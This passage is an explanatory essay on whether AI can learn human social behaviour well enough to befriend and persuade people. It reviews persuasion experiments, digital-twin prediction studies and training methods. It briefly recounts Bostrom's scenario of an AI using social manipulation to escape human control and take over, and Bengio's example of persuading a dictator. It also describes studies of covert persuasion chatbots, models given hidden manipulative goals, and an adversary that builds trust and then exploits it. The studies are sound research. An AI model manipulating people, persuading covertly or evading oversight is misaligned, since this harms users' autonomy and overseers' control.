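# Can a machine learn human social behaviour well enough to build relationships and persuade people?

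## What does the question ask?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. For example, a chatbot might argue for a policy, ask for a donation or recommend a hotel. Most such systems are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can hold a conversation in ordinary language. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and that political campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

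In 1953 the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues named four things to consider in any attempt to persuade: who is speaking, what they say, who is listening, and how long the response lasts. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) applies that list to machines. Friendship is relevant because who is speaking includes how trustworthy the speaker is. Some people use chatbots for company, romance or emotional support, and a machine they trust as a friend may be well placed to influence them.

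### The argument

An old argument holds that machines should become good at both friendship and persuasion. It has three premises:

1. Human social behaviour has regularities. People in similar situations tend to respond in similar ways to a greeting, a compliment, a price or a request.
2. A learner can extract these regularities from data. Marketers and election campaigners have already done some of this and turned the results into method.
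3. A machine lacks many of the limits of a human persuader, such as fatigue.

The conclusion is that a machine could befriend and persuade people as well as skilled humans do, or better.

Each premise is true to some degree, and the argument depends on how true each one is. People may behave predictably as a group even if any one person is hard to predict. Professionals can have a method that persuades few people. A canvasser who never tires gains little if nobody opens the door, because removing a limit helps only if that limit was what held persuaders back.

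The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an ambitious version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom lists "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. The AI would use it to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. It might start without social skills, since an AI that was good at AI research could build them for itself. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI could out-argue every professional debater and still fall far short. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the underlying assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

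*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) compares persuasion beyond the human level to an intelligent adult talking a child into things that are not in the child's interest. It adds that where a few people hold most of the power, an AI might need to persuade only one of them, such as a dictator. The analogy works only if adults would be as vulnerable to the AI's persuasion as children are to that of adults, which is disputed.

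Burtell and Woodside give a more everyday example. Door-to-door campaigning is expensive and depends on volunteers, while an AI system could tailor a message to each of millions of people, as part of an ongoing relationship. In their account, the persuasion need not be intended. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a language model he was testing, was sentient, though Google had not meant the model to persuade anyone of that.

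Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post of 25 October 2023 that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described a different worry, that a single model the whole world talks to might gradually convince people of something without anyone, or the model itself, intending it.

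Sceptics reply that people are hard to persuade because they ignore most messages and distrust strangers who want something from them. Skilled professionals with large budgets have tried to persuade people for decades with modest results, so a machine that masters their methods may get modest results too. The economist Tyler Cowen expressed a mild version of this view when he interviewed Altman, drawing on his experience as a professor.

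Part of the dispute is now out of date, because Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. A sceptic can accept that result and still doubt that such conversations happen often in ordinary life, or that they change much when they do.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Bostrom's phrase "social manipulation" suggests trickery, but a machine could also persuade people by giving them good reasons. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat persuasion as an umbrella term that covers both. It differs from coercion, such as a threat of violence, in that the person can at least in theory resist it. Under the umbrella they place:

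- **Rational persuasion**, which provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- **Manipulation**, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's own decision-making.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving reasons they can inspect. Some forms, such as playing on someone's guilt, involve no falsehood. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by what a system produces and its likely effect, so they avoid the question of whether a machine can intend anything.

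They admit that the line is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames a client about their body. Some chatbots are also hard to classify. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Users could weigh the arguments, but they did not know that the chatbot had been told to change their minds. Many philosophers regard such concealment as a mark of manipulation, though some dispute that manipulation has to be covert. A chatbot that supports its case with a long list of statistics is persuading rationally if they are accurate and misrepresenting information if some are false, but the user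 may not be able to tell which.

A fair method can still lead to a bad result. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who accepts good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured method and result separately in a follow-up, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. They told the model to use particular manipulative techniques in one condition, and in another gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting these techniques is therefore a poor way to estimate influence, and we can't tell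 how the model changed someone's mind just by measuring the change.

### Four outcomes

"Persuading" someone can mean several things, none of which guarantees the others. Suppose a woman talks to a charity's chatbot. She may then think better of the charity (a changed attitude), say she will give £20 (a changed intention), actually give it (an act), or come back every week because she enjoys the chatbot's company (a lasting relationship).

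Attitudes are the easiest to measure, since a researcher need only ask about them, and most studies of AI persuasion measure only those. Hovland and colleagues used "opinion" for the answer a person usually gives to a question and "attitude" for an inclination to approach or avoid something. Burtell and Woodside consider the inclination more important because it is closer to what people do. Researchers now commonly treat a rating on a scale as an attitude, although it is still an answer to a question, and so closer to what Hovland and colleagues called an opinion.

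*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) provides the best evidence for treating attitudes and actions separately. In its experiments, AI tried to win both support and signatures for real petitions. The effect on signing varied little across the persuasive strategies tested, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. The effect on support varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies produced no significant change in attitude. The researchers found no evidence that the two effects were correlated. One likely reason is that AI can get people who already agree to act, which a study of attitudes alone would miss. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, so the same may not hold for a vote or a large purchase.

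Intentions fall between the two. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants what they believed, then whether they would commit in principle, and then whether they would commit money. Each step requires more of the participant than the last, so a machine might influence what people believe but fail to get them to commit money.

A relationship is harder to measure because it develops over time and no single question can establish whether one exists. Researchers can track parts of it, such as trust. In a study by Velez and colleagues, participants were paid to use the chatbot for four weeks before the researchers tried to persuade anyone about basic income. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly over those weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. A relationship can also be a means to the other outcomes. Burtell and Woodside warn that a company or campaign could use people's trust in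 a companion to sell them something or change their politics.

### How researchers measure an effect

People change their answers for many reasons, including being asked the same question twice. To isolate the effect of a message, researchers randomly divide participants into a group that sees it and a control group that doesn't. Random division makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

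Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had them exchange written messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then asked them again. Their control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards.

The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, as the chatbot did, so their comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. If the cards also persuade people, the result will be smaller than it would have been if the control group had received no message.

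Researchers report effects in two main units. A percentage point is one unit on a 0 to 100 scale, or one person in a hundred, depending on what the study measures. A standard deviation describes how widely answers spread around their average; when answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of it. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation allows comparison between studies that used different scales:

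effect in standard deviations = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a town asks 2,000 residents to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that it should build a swimming pool. Half of them first talk to a chatbot that argues for the pool. Their average rating is 55, the other half's is 50, and the standard deviation is 25. The effect is 5 percentage points, or 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations. If residents' opinions were closer together, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 standard deviations.

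The town could also measure the effect by counting supporters, meaning residents who answer above 50. If answers follow a bell curve, their share would rise from 50% to about 58%. The same conversations would therefore raise the average answer by 5 points and the share of supporters by about 8 percentage points.

The gap can be wider in real data. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation moved views on basic income by 0.36 standard deviations. That was 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12% of the scale's length. They then treated support on one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes vote in an imaginary referendum, and the shift was 21 percentage points. A modest change in views can change many votes when many people are close to the line between yes and no.

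### Survey experiments and field experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, randomly assign each a message or conversation, and question them, usually straight afterwards. Nearly everyone in the treated group receives the message, because receiving it is the task. In a field experiment, researchers also assign people at random, but people stay in their ordinary setting, where they may ignore the message or never come across it.

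Velez and colleagues tested persuasion during ongoing chatbot use. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a general-purpose chatbot to use as they liked, but paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on basic income, while everyone else had an ordinary version. At the end, some people with the ordinary version had a single, openly persuasive conversation inside a survey, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in the imaginary referendum.

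The covert figure estimates what a company would achieve by giving its chatbot such an instruction. It averages over everyone whose chatbot had the instruction, including the 40% who never had a conversation in which basic income came up. The survey figure estimates the effect of a conversation on a person who has it. The covert chatbot hinted, while the survey chatbot argued openly, and the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended, so the tenfold gap is not purely a difference between field and survey.

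Survey experiments may overstate how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary life, because few people choose to sit through a political argument with one. Velez and colleagues point out that the experiments may also understate the effect, because participants use an unfamiliar chatbot once, while a commercial chatbot may have detailed information about its user and months in which to repeat its points.

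## How predictable is human social behaviour?

The argument's first premise, that human social behaviour has regularities, is easy to confirm for groups and much harder to confirm for individuals. Take the town that wants to know what its residents think of a swimming pool. Suppose that, before anyone talks to the chatbot, the average rating is 50 out of 100 and the standard deviation is 25. Someone who guesses 50 for every resident will typically be wrong by about 25 points. Someone who wants only the average can ask 1,000 residents chosen at random and will typically get it right to within a point, because most of the differences between residents cancel out:

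typical error of an average = standard deviation ÷ √(number of people asked) = 25 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.8

The same cancelling helps marketers forecast how many people will buy a brand without knowing which people will, but it doesn't help a persuader who wants to know what one particular resident thinks.

### What goes into one person's answer

How much of the difference between one person and the average could anyone predict? Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, answer this by treating each answer to a survey question as a sum of four parts:

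answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific response + noise

The item mean is the average answer people give to a question. The other three parts make up a person's deviation from that average. The first is a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people to most questions. The second is a lasting view specific to one question, such as a dislike of coriander. The third is noise, which is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again.

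To separate noise from other sources of deviation, researchers need people who have answered the same questions twice. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of such people, Twin-2K-500, in *Database Report*. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background, then repeated 88 of the questions a few weeks later. Ahn and colleagues analysed 49 of the repeated questions. Noise accounted for 38.8% of the variance of the deviations (the square of their standard deviation), general tendency for 6.4%, and question-specific responses for 54.8%.

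Suppose those shares hold in the town. With a standard deviation of 25, the typical size of each part is about 6 points for general tendency, 19 for the question-specific response and 16 for noise. Now take an invented resident, Nadia, who tends to give high ratings (+6) and swims every week (+18). On the day of the survey she has just paid a large tax bill (−10):

50 + 6 + 18 − 10 = 64

A month later she has forgotten the bill. Her lasting view of the pool is still 74, but the hot weather adds 5, so she answers 79. A prediction of this second answer from the town's average would be wrong by 29 points, one from her general tendency by 23, and one that copied her first answer by 15. Someone who knew everything stable about her would still be wrong by 5.

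Noise is unpredictable, so any predictor could explain at most the other 61.2%. Nearly all of that is specific to the question. Knowing that Nadia gives generous ratings helps a little in predicting her answers, but knowing that she swims helps much more.

Ahn and colleagues then tested digital twins, which are language models given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would. The twins in this dataset came from GPT-4.1-mini, which had each person's answers to other questions but not to the ones being tested. Its predictions explained 5.28% of the variance in deviations. The table compares this with other ways of predicting the same answers. The errors in the table are calculated for a question with a standard deviation of 25, with each prediction scaled in the best possible way.

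| What the prediction uses | Variance in deviations explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The average answer only | 0% | 25.0 points |
| A language model with the person's other answers | 5.3% | 24.3 points |
| A statistical model that has also learned from other people's answers to the same question | 15.4% | 23.0 points |
| The person's own answer a few weeks earlier | 37.5% | 19.8 points |
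| Everything stable about the person | 61.2% | 15.6 points |

The language model predicted people's answers less accurately than guessing the average answer to each item for everyone. On a scale where 100 means exact agreement, the model scored 72.65 and the average scored 75.56. People's own earlier answers scored 81.63. The average also scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher than the model in the three other datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined.

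The model's predictions still reflected some information about the individual. In one of the other datasets, when Ahn and colleagues assigned each person's predictions to somebody else, the share of variance explained fell from 4.44% to almost nothing. But the model's average answer to a question in Twin-2K-500 was typically 11.5 points away from the human average. Comparing the model with the item mean is somewhat unfair, because the item mean comes from other people's answers to the same question, which the model didn't have. A persuader could get such answers with a small survey, though.

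Toubia and colleagues found that their digital twins were about 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test and found that guessing the average answer to each question scores 92.6% on the same measure. They also reviewed 52 studies that had applied simulated respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported how well guessing the average would have done.

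### Digital twins in new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the largest test of digital twins, gave a similar result. Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 new studies with people from the same panel, measuring 164 outcomes that ranged from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. They had the twins answer the same questions and compared each twin's answers with those of its human counterpart.

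Across outcomes, the correlation between twins and people averaged about 0.20, where 1 means the twins ranked people from low to high perfectly and 0 means they did no better than chance. For twins given only a person's demographics, such as age, income and political party, the correlation was 0.145. The extra information made almost no difference to accuracy. The full twins scored 0.748 out of 1, those given only demographics scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

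Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted human behaviour:

- Twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They relied on stereotypes. A full twin's answers were closer to those of a twin built from demographics than to those of the actual person.
- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
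- They leaned towards certain opinions. Twins trusted other people more than their counterparts did, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found online targeting less intrusive.
- They were too rational and knew too much. They answered factual questions almost perfectly and failed to show some well-known human biases.

The biases would matter to a persuader. They included the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option to a menu makes a similar but better option more popular, and the tendency to stay with the default option. Twins did show a strong default effect in a famous published experiment, but not in a new one, which suggests that the first result came from accounts of it in their training data. A marketer who used twins to test techniques that rely on these biases could wrongly conclude that the techniques don't work.

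The language model only partly explains the weak correlations. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data, together with answers from up to 650 other people to the question being predicted, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Five hundred answers about someone's personality, reasoning and finances apparently contain limited information about what that person will say on an unrelated subject.

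### What two hours of interviewing adds

Better information about people makes their digital twins more accurate on some questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and played games for money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, as it predicted each participant would.

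Choosing the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, and demographics raised that only to 60.4%. With the interview the figure was 69.4%, and with the interview and surveys together it was 72.8%. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The best twins therefore covered about two thirds of the distance between a guess that ignores the individual and the person's own consistency. That is real prediction of individuals, and a much better result than Ahn and colleagues found. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.)

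One likely reason for the difference is how closely the personal information matched the questions. The General Social Survey and the interviews both covered religion, politics, work and family. Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that duplicated the interview, but the interviews still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions studying full time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The twins in Ahn and colleagues' analysis showed the same pattern. On ten questions about support for policies, they recovered question-specific responses that accounted for 13.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4% on 29 unrelated questions.

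A more capable model may also have helped, but Park and colleagues' evidence suggests that the information mattered more. A small open model given the same interviews and surveys was right 69.0% of the time, well above Claude's accuracy with demographics alone.

The games produced no such gain. They included dividing money with a stranger, deciding whether to trust one, and contributing to a common pot, so they are closer to social behaviour than survey questions are. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. What people said about themselves was not enough to predict how they would treat someone else when money was at stake.

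### Models trained on behaviour

Ordinary language models learn mainly from text, and developers then train them to be helpful, which may not teach them to imitate people. Several groups have therefore trained models on records of what people did.

Marcel Binz and colleagues described the best known of these, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made it by further training Llama, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment, and it also predicted choices well in some experiments that differed from those in its training.

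Most of those experiments were laboratory tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between gambles, where a person's earlier choices predict the next one well. Predicting answers on a new subject is harder. When Peng and colleagues based their digital twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest the reason may be that Centaur is built on an older Llama model, or that the format of the questions was unfamiliar to it.

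Chiron, released in November 2026, covers much more of social life. Ye, Huo and colleagues (*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, 2026) built it by training an open model from the Qwen family to estimate people's psychological traits from what they have written or answered, predict their other answers, and reproduce the spread of answers in published experiments. The training and test data included 288,307 personal records and 1.4 million individual decisions.

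Across 29 kinds of behaviour, mostly questionnaires, Chiron predicted 50.4% of people's withheld answers exactly, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash predicted between 39.3% and 41.8%. This doesn't establish that Chiron has overcome the difficulty of predicting individuals. For 25 of the 29 kinds of behaviour, Chiron had trained on other people's answers to the same kinds of questions, so it could have gained a good deal by learning which answers are common. Ye and colleagues' main results don't test this, because they compare Chiron with other language models and not with a guess that gives everyone the most common answer.

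Chiron's lead shrank from almost ten points in the 25 familiar areas to about two in the remaining four, which were absent from its prediction training. It scored 39.1% there, against 37.0% for the best of the other models. Ahn and colleagues found a similar drop in a different model trained on social science experiments. It explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations in the studies it had trained on, but only 0.73% in new ones, less than an untrained model.

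Chiron's estimates of personality and mood are better evidence that it can tell people apart. Ye and colleagues compared these estimates, made from people's writing, with the same people's questionnaire scores. Chiron's correlation averaged 0.39, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the other language models. A model could not achieve such a correlation by giving everyone the average score. Chiron's advance is real but modest, since a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variance between people.

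### Simulated experiments

A persuader may care more about what would change people's minds than about what they think now. In principle, a language model could help by simulating an experiment. It would answer questions in the role of many different people who have seen a message, then in the role of many who haven't. The difference between the two sets of answers is the message's predicted effect.

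*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters. Many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have remembered their results. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found similar accuracy for a single large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with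 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

A high correlation means that the model can tell large effects from small ones, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong. In five experiments simulated by Park and colleagues' best twins, the correlation was 0.92, yet the median prediction was 4.9 times the actual effect. One cause is that simulated people's answers vary too little, which makes the same change in the average a larger effect when measured in standard deviations.

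Ye and colleagues trained Chiron to correct this by reproducing the spread of human answers. In 15 experiments it had not trained on, Chiron got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of comparisons. Its estimates of effect size were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for the other leading models. This is a large improvement, but an error of 0.22 is still big for someone studying persuasion, because it is more than six times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion in Velez and colleagues' study.

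Models are also worse at predicting effects that depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer*, which reviews earlier work, reports that a GPT-4 simulation of 154 psychology experiments recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Matching messages to audiences requires predicting interactions.

Li and Ji (2026) show in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that a simulation can give realistic answers and still get effects wrong. Suppose average support is really 50 without a message and 55 with it, while a simulation gives 54 and 53. Both simulated averages are within 4 points of the truth, but in the simulation the message lowers support by 1 point, when it really raises it by 5.

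Li and Ji tested whether language models that give realistic individual answers also estimate the effects of messages accurately. They used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 messages or exercises, and compared three small and now old language models with simple statistical models fitted to the same kind of data. The language models' errors were only 7% larger than the statistical models' on individual answers, but 2.1 times as large on the effects of the messages and exercises. Across countries, the correlation between how realistic the answers were and how accurate the estimated effects were was 0.10. Choosing the instructions that produced the most realistic answers usually made the estimates of effects worse.

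Estimates were less accurate for what people did than for what they believed or supported. Belief in climate change and taking action on it had a correlation of only 0.11 among the human participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulations, depending on the instructions. The models' estimates seem to reflect an assumption that people who are persuaded will act accordingly. The petition experiments also cast doubt on this assumption, since the effects on support and on signing showed no clear relationship.

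Newer models may do better at all of this, but the logical point would still hold. A persuader would need to check a simulation's predicted effects against real experiments before relying on them.

### Predicting lives

Survey answers are fairly easy to predict, because people give them at once and in a controlled setting. What happens to someone over several years also depends on accidents, other people and decisions not yet made. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how far such outcomes can be predicted.

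The organisers gave researchers thousands of variables about more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The organisers withheld the outcomes for some families and used them to score the predictions. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average for everyone.

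Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well. The contest took place before modern language models, and the data may have omitted things that mattered, such as a helpful teacher or a parent's illness. Still, the teams did only slightly better than predicting the average, even though they had far more information about these families than most persuaders have about anyone.

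This matters for the more ambitious versions of the argument, because predicting whether a friendship will last or where years of influence will lead is more like what the Fragile Families teams attempted than like predicting someone's reply to a compliment. A machine that stays in contact has one advantage over those teams, since it can keep observing the person and change course.

### Does a persuader need to predict the individual?

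A persuader who sends everyone the same message needs to know only which message works best on average. Campaigners try to forecast this. Knowing about individuals helps only if different people respond best to different messages and the persuader can tell which message suits each person.

Suppose the town's chatbot has two arguments for the pool, one about health and one about saving money. Half of the residents care mainly about health and half mainly about taxes. The health argument moves the first group by 8 points and the second by 2. The money argument moves them by 1 and 5. If the chatbot gives everyone the health argument, it gains 5 points on average. If it gives each person the right argument, it gains 6.5. Now suppose it guesses each resident's group correctly 70% of the time:

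health group: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9
tax group: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1
average: (5.9 + 4.1) ÷ 2 = 5.0

At this level of accuracy, tailoring no longer helps, and with less accurate guesses the chatbot would do better to send everyone the same message. The threshold would be different with other numbers, but the best single message often achieves much of the possible effect.

Tailoring also requires a harder prediction than those most researchers have tested. A twin that can predict Nadia's rating of the pool cannot necessarily predict what would change it. Her response to an argument is the difference between what she would say after hearing it and what she would say otherwise, and nobody can observe both. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins could reproduce the average effects of experiments but provided little information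 about which individuals differ from those averages.

Weak predictions can still be useful for deciding whom to approach. If answers follow a bell curve and the twins' predictions correlate with them at 0.2, the 10% of residents the twins rank highest will, on average, rate the pool about 9 points higher than residents as a whole. That would help a campaign looking for people to sign a petition, especially if the ranking cost almost nothing.

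A persuader in a conversation also doesn't need to predict everything in advance, because it can ask. Nadia might mention within a minute that she swims, which no personality test would have revealed. When Park and colleagues gave their twins only a random fifth of each interview, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the twins kept most of their advantage. A chatbot could learn as much from half an hour of ordinary talk if the talk touched on the relevant subjects and the person was candid.

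Knowing how people behave on average is least useful when there is only one target, such as the dictator an AI persuades in a scenario imagined by Bengio and colleagues. A campaign can be wrong about most individuals and still gain votes, because its errors are spread over many people. An AI trying to persuade one person would need to learn that person's views and reactions, and a single bad mistake might end the conversation.

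## How does a machine learn what moves people?

To persuade people, a machine has to predict what they will say and learn which of its own words will change what they say or do. A language model can learn about this from text, from people's judgements of its replies, and from what people do after reading them. Developers use the first two sources for almost every commercial chatbot. The third comes closest to direct training in persuasion.

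### Learning from text

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word in trillions of words of text. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) At each point the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the training procedure penalises it according to the probability it gave the right one:

penalty = −ln(probability of the actual next word)

The penalty is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty slightly smaller and goes on to the next example.

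Much of this text consists of people responding to one another. Suppose a landlord's letter announces a 20% rent rise, and the tenant's reply begins "I was". A model that has learned from many such exchanges will give "shocked" a higher probability than "delighted". If the landlord had offered a free month instead, "delighted" would be more likely. The model learns how tenants react to a rent rise because this helps it predict the next word, so nobody has to write a rule for it. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) makes the same point about the social patterns, biases and attitudes latent in the training text. It also cautions that a model that seems to predict people is drawing on patterns in language.

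The text a model learns from is a poor record of persuasion. It contains millions of arguments but rarely shows whether a reader changed their mind, and people who ignore a message usually leave no text. A model can therefore learn how people write letters meant to persuade without learning whether those letters work.

Researchers can fill part of this gap with better records. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies outside its training data, the best model matched the spread of human answers 26% better than the same model without this training and 13% better than GPT-4o, which is a gain in predicting groups rather than individuals.

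### Learning from people's judgements

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a question as readily as answer it. Post-training turns it into something people can talk to. Developers usually start by showing it good replies to imitate, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use people's preferences, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
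2. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score.
3. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The reward model's scores have to explain the choices people made. A common formula for this is:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

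If A scores one point more than B, for example, people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

This stage probably explains much of a chatbot's apparent tact, since people tend to prefer clear, polite and attentive replies. But liking a reply is different from being moved by it. A person may rate a balanced summary highly without changing their opinion, or give a poor rating to a blunt warning that gets them to see a doctor.

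### Steering people's choices

Training a machine on what people do requires a very large number of human reactions, which are slow to collect. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, got round this by training one system to imitate people and a second to steer the first. The imitator was a small neural network that predicted a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. It built on *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), which trained such networks on the choices of 101 people, two thirds of whom had depression or bipolar disorder. The second system, the "adversary", practised on the imitator hundreds of thousands of times before the researchers tested it on people in three tasks.

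In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a cent. The adversary decided in advance which square would pay on each turn. It had to give both squares 25 winning turns, yet make people prefer one of them, the target. The imitator had learned from 484 people, and the adversary was then tested on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. In simulations, the adversary started by rewarding the target square until players settled on it. It then placed the other square's rewards on turns when players were unlikely to choose it, so they never saw most of those rewards.

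The second task tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the individual. The 139 participants who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could hand some to a partner. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers trained the imitator on 232 people whose partner had repaid at random, then trained two adversaries to play the partner, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make both players' earnings equal. Each did better at its goal than random repayment did, in tests with 209 and 155 participants respectively. The first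 adversary began by repaying generously, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round.

These are narrow tasks with tiny stakes and no conversation, so they are weak evidence of how easily a machine could change someone's politics. But they show that a machine given only a record of choices and a goal can discover a strategy such as building trust and then exploiting it. The strategy depended on an accurate model of people. When the researchers trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm and then tested it on their imitation of humans, the imitation chose the target square only 58% of the time.

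Other researchers have applied the same idea to conversation, with one language model as persuader and another as listener. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model this way. It became much more persuasive to another Llama model, though still less so than the leading models of the time. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also measures the simulated listener's belief after every turn and rewards the persuader for each change. This provides plenty of feedback without human listeners, but the persuader may learn what moves language models rather than people. The earlier tests showed that simulations often get the size of a message's effect wrong, and a persuader will be rewarded for replies that work only because of such errors. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing on people, retraining the imitator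 on the results and repeating.

### Learning from clicks

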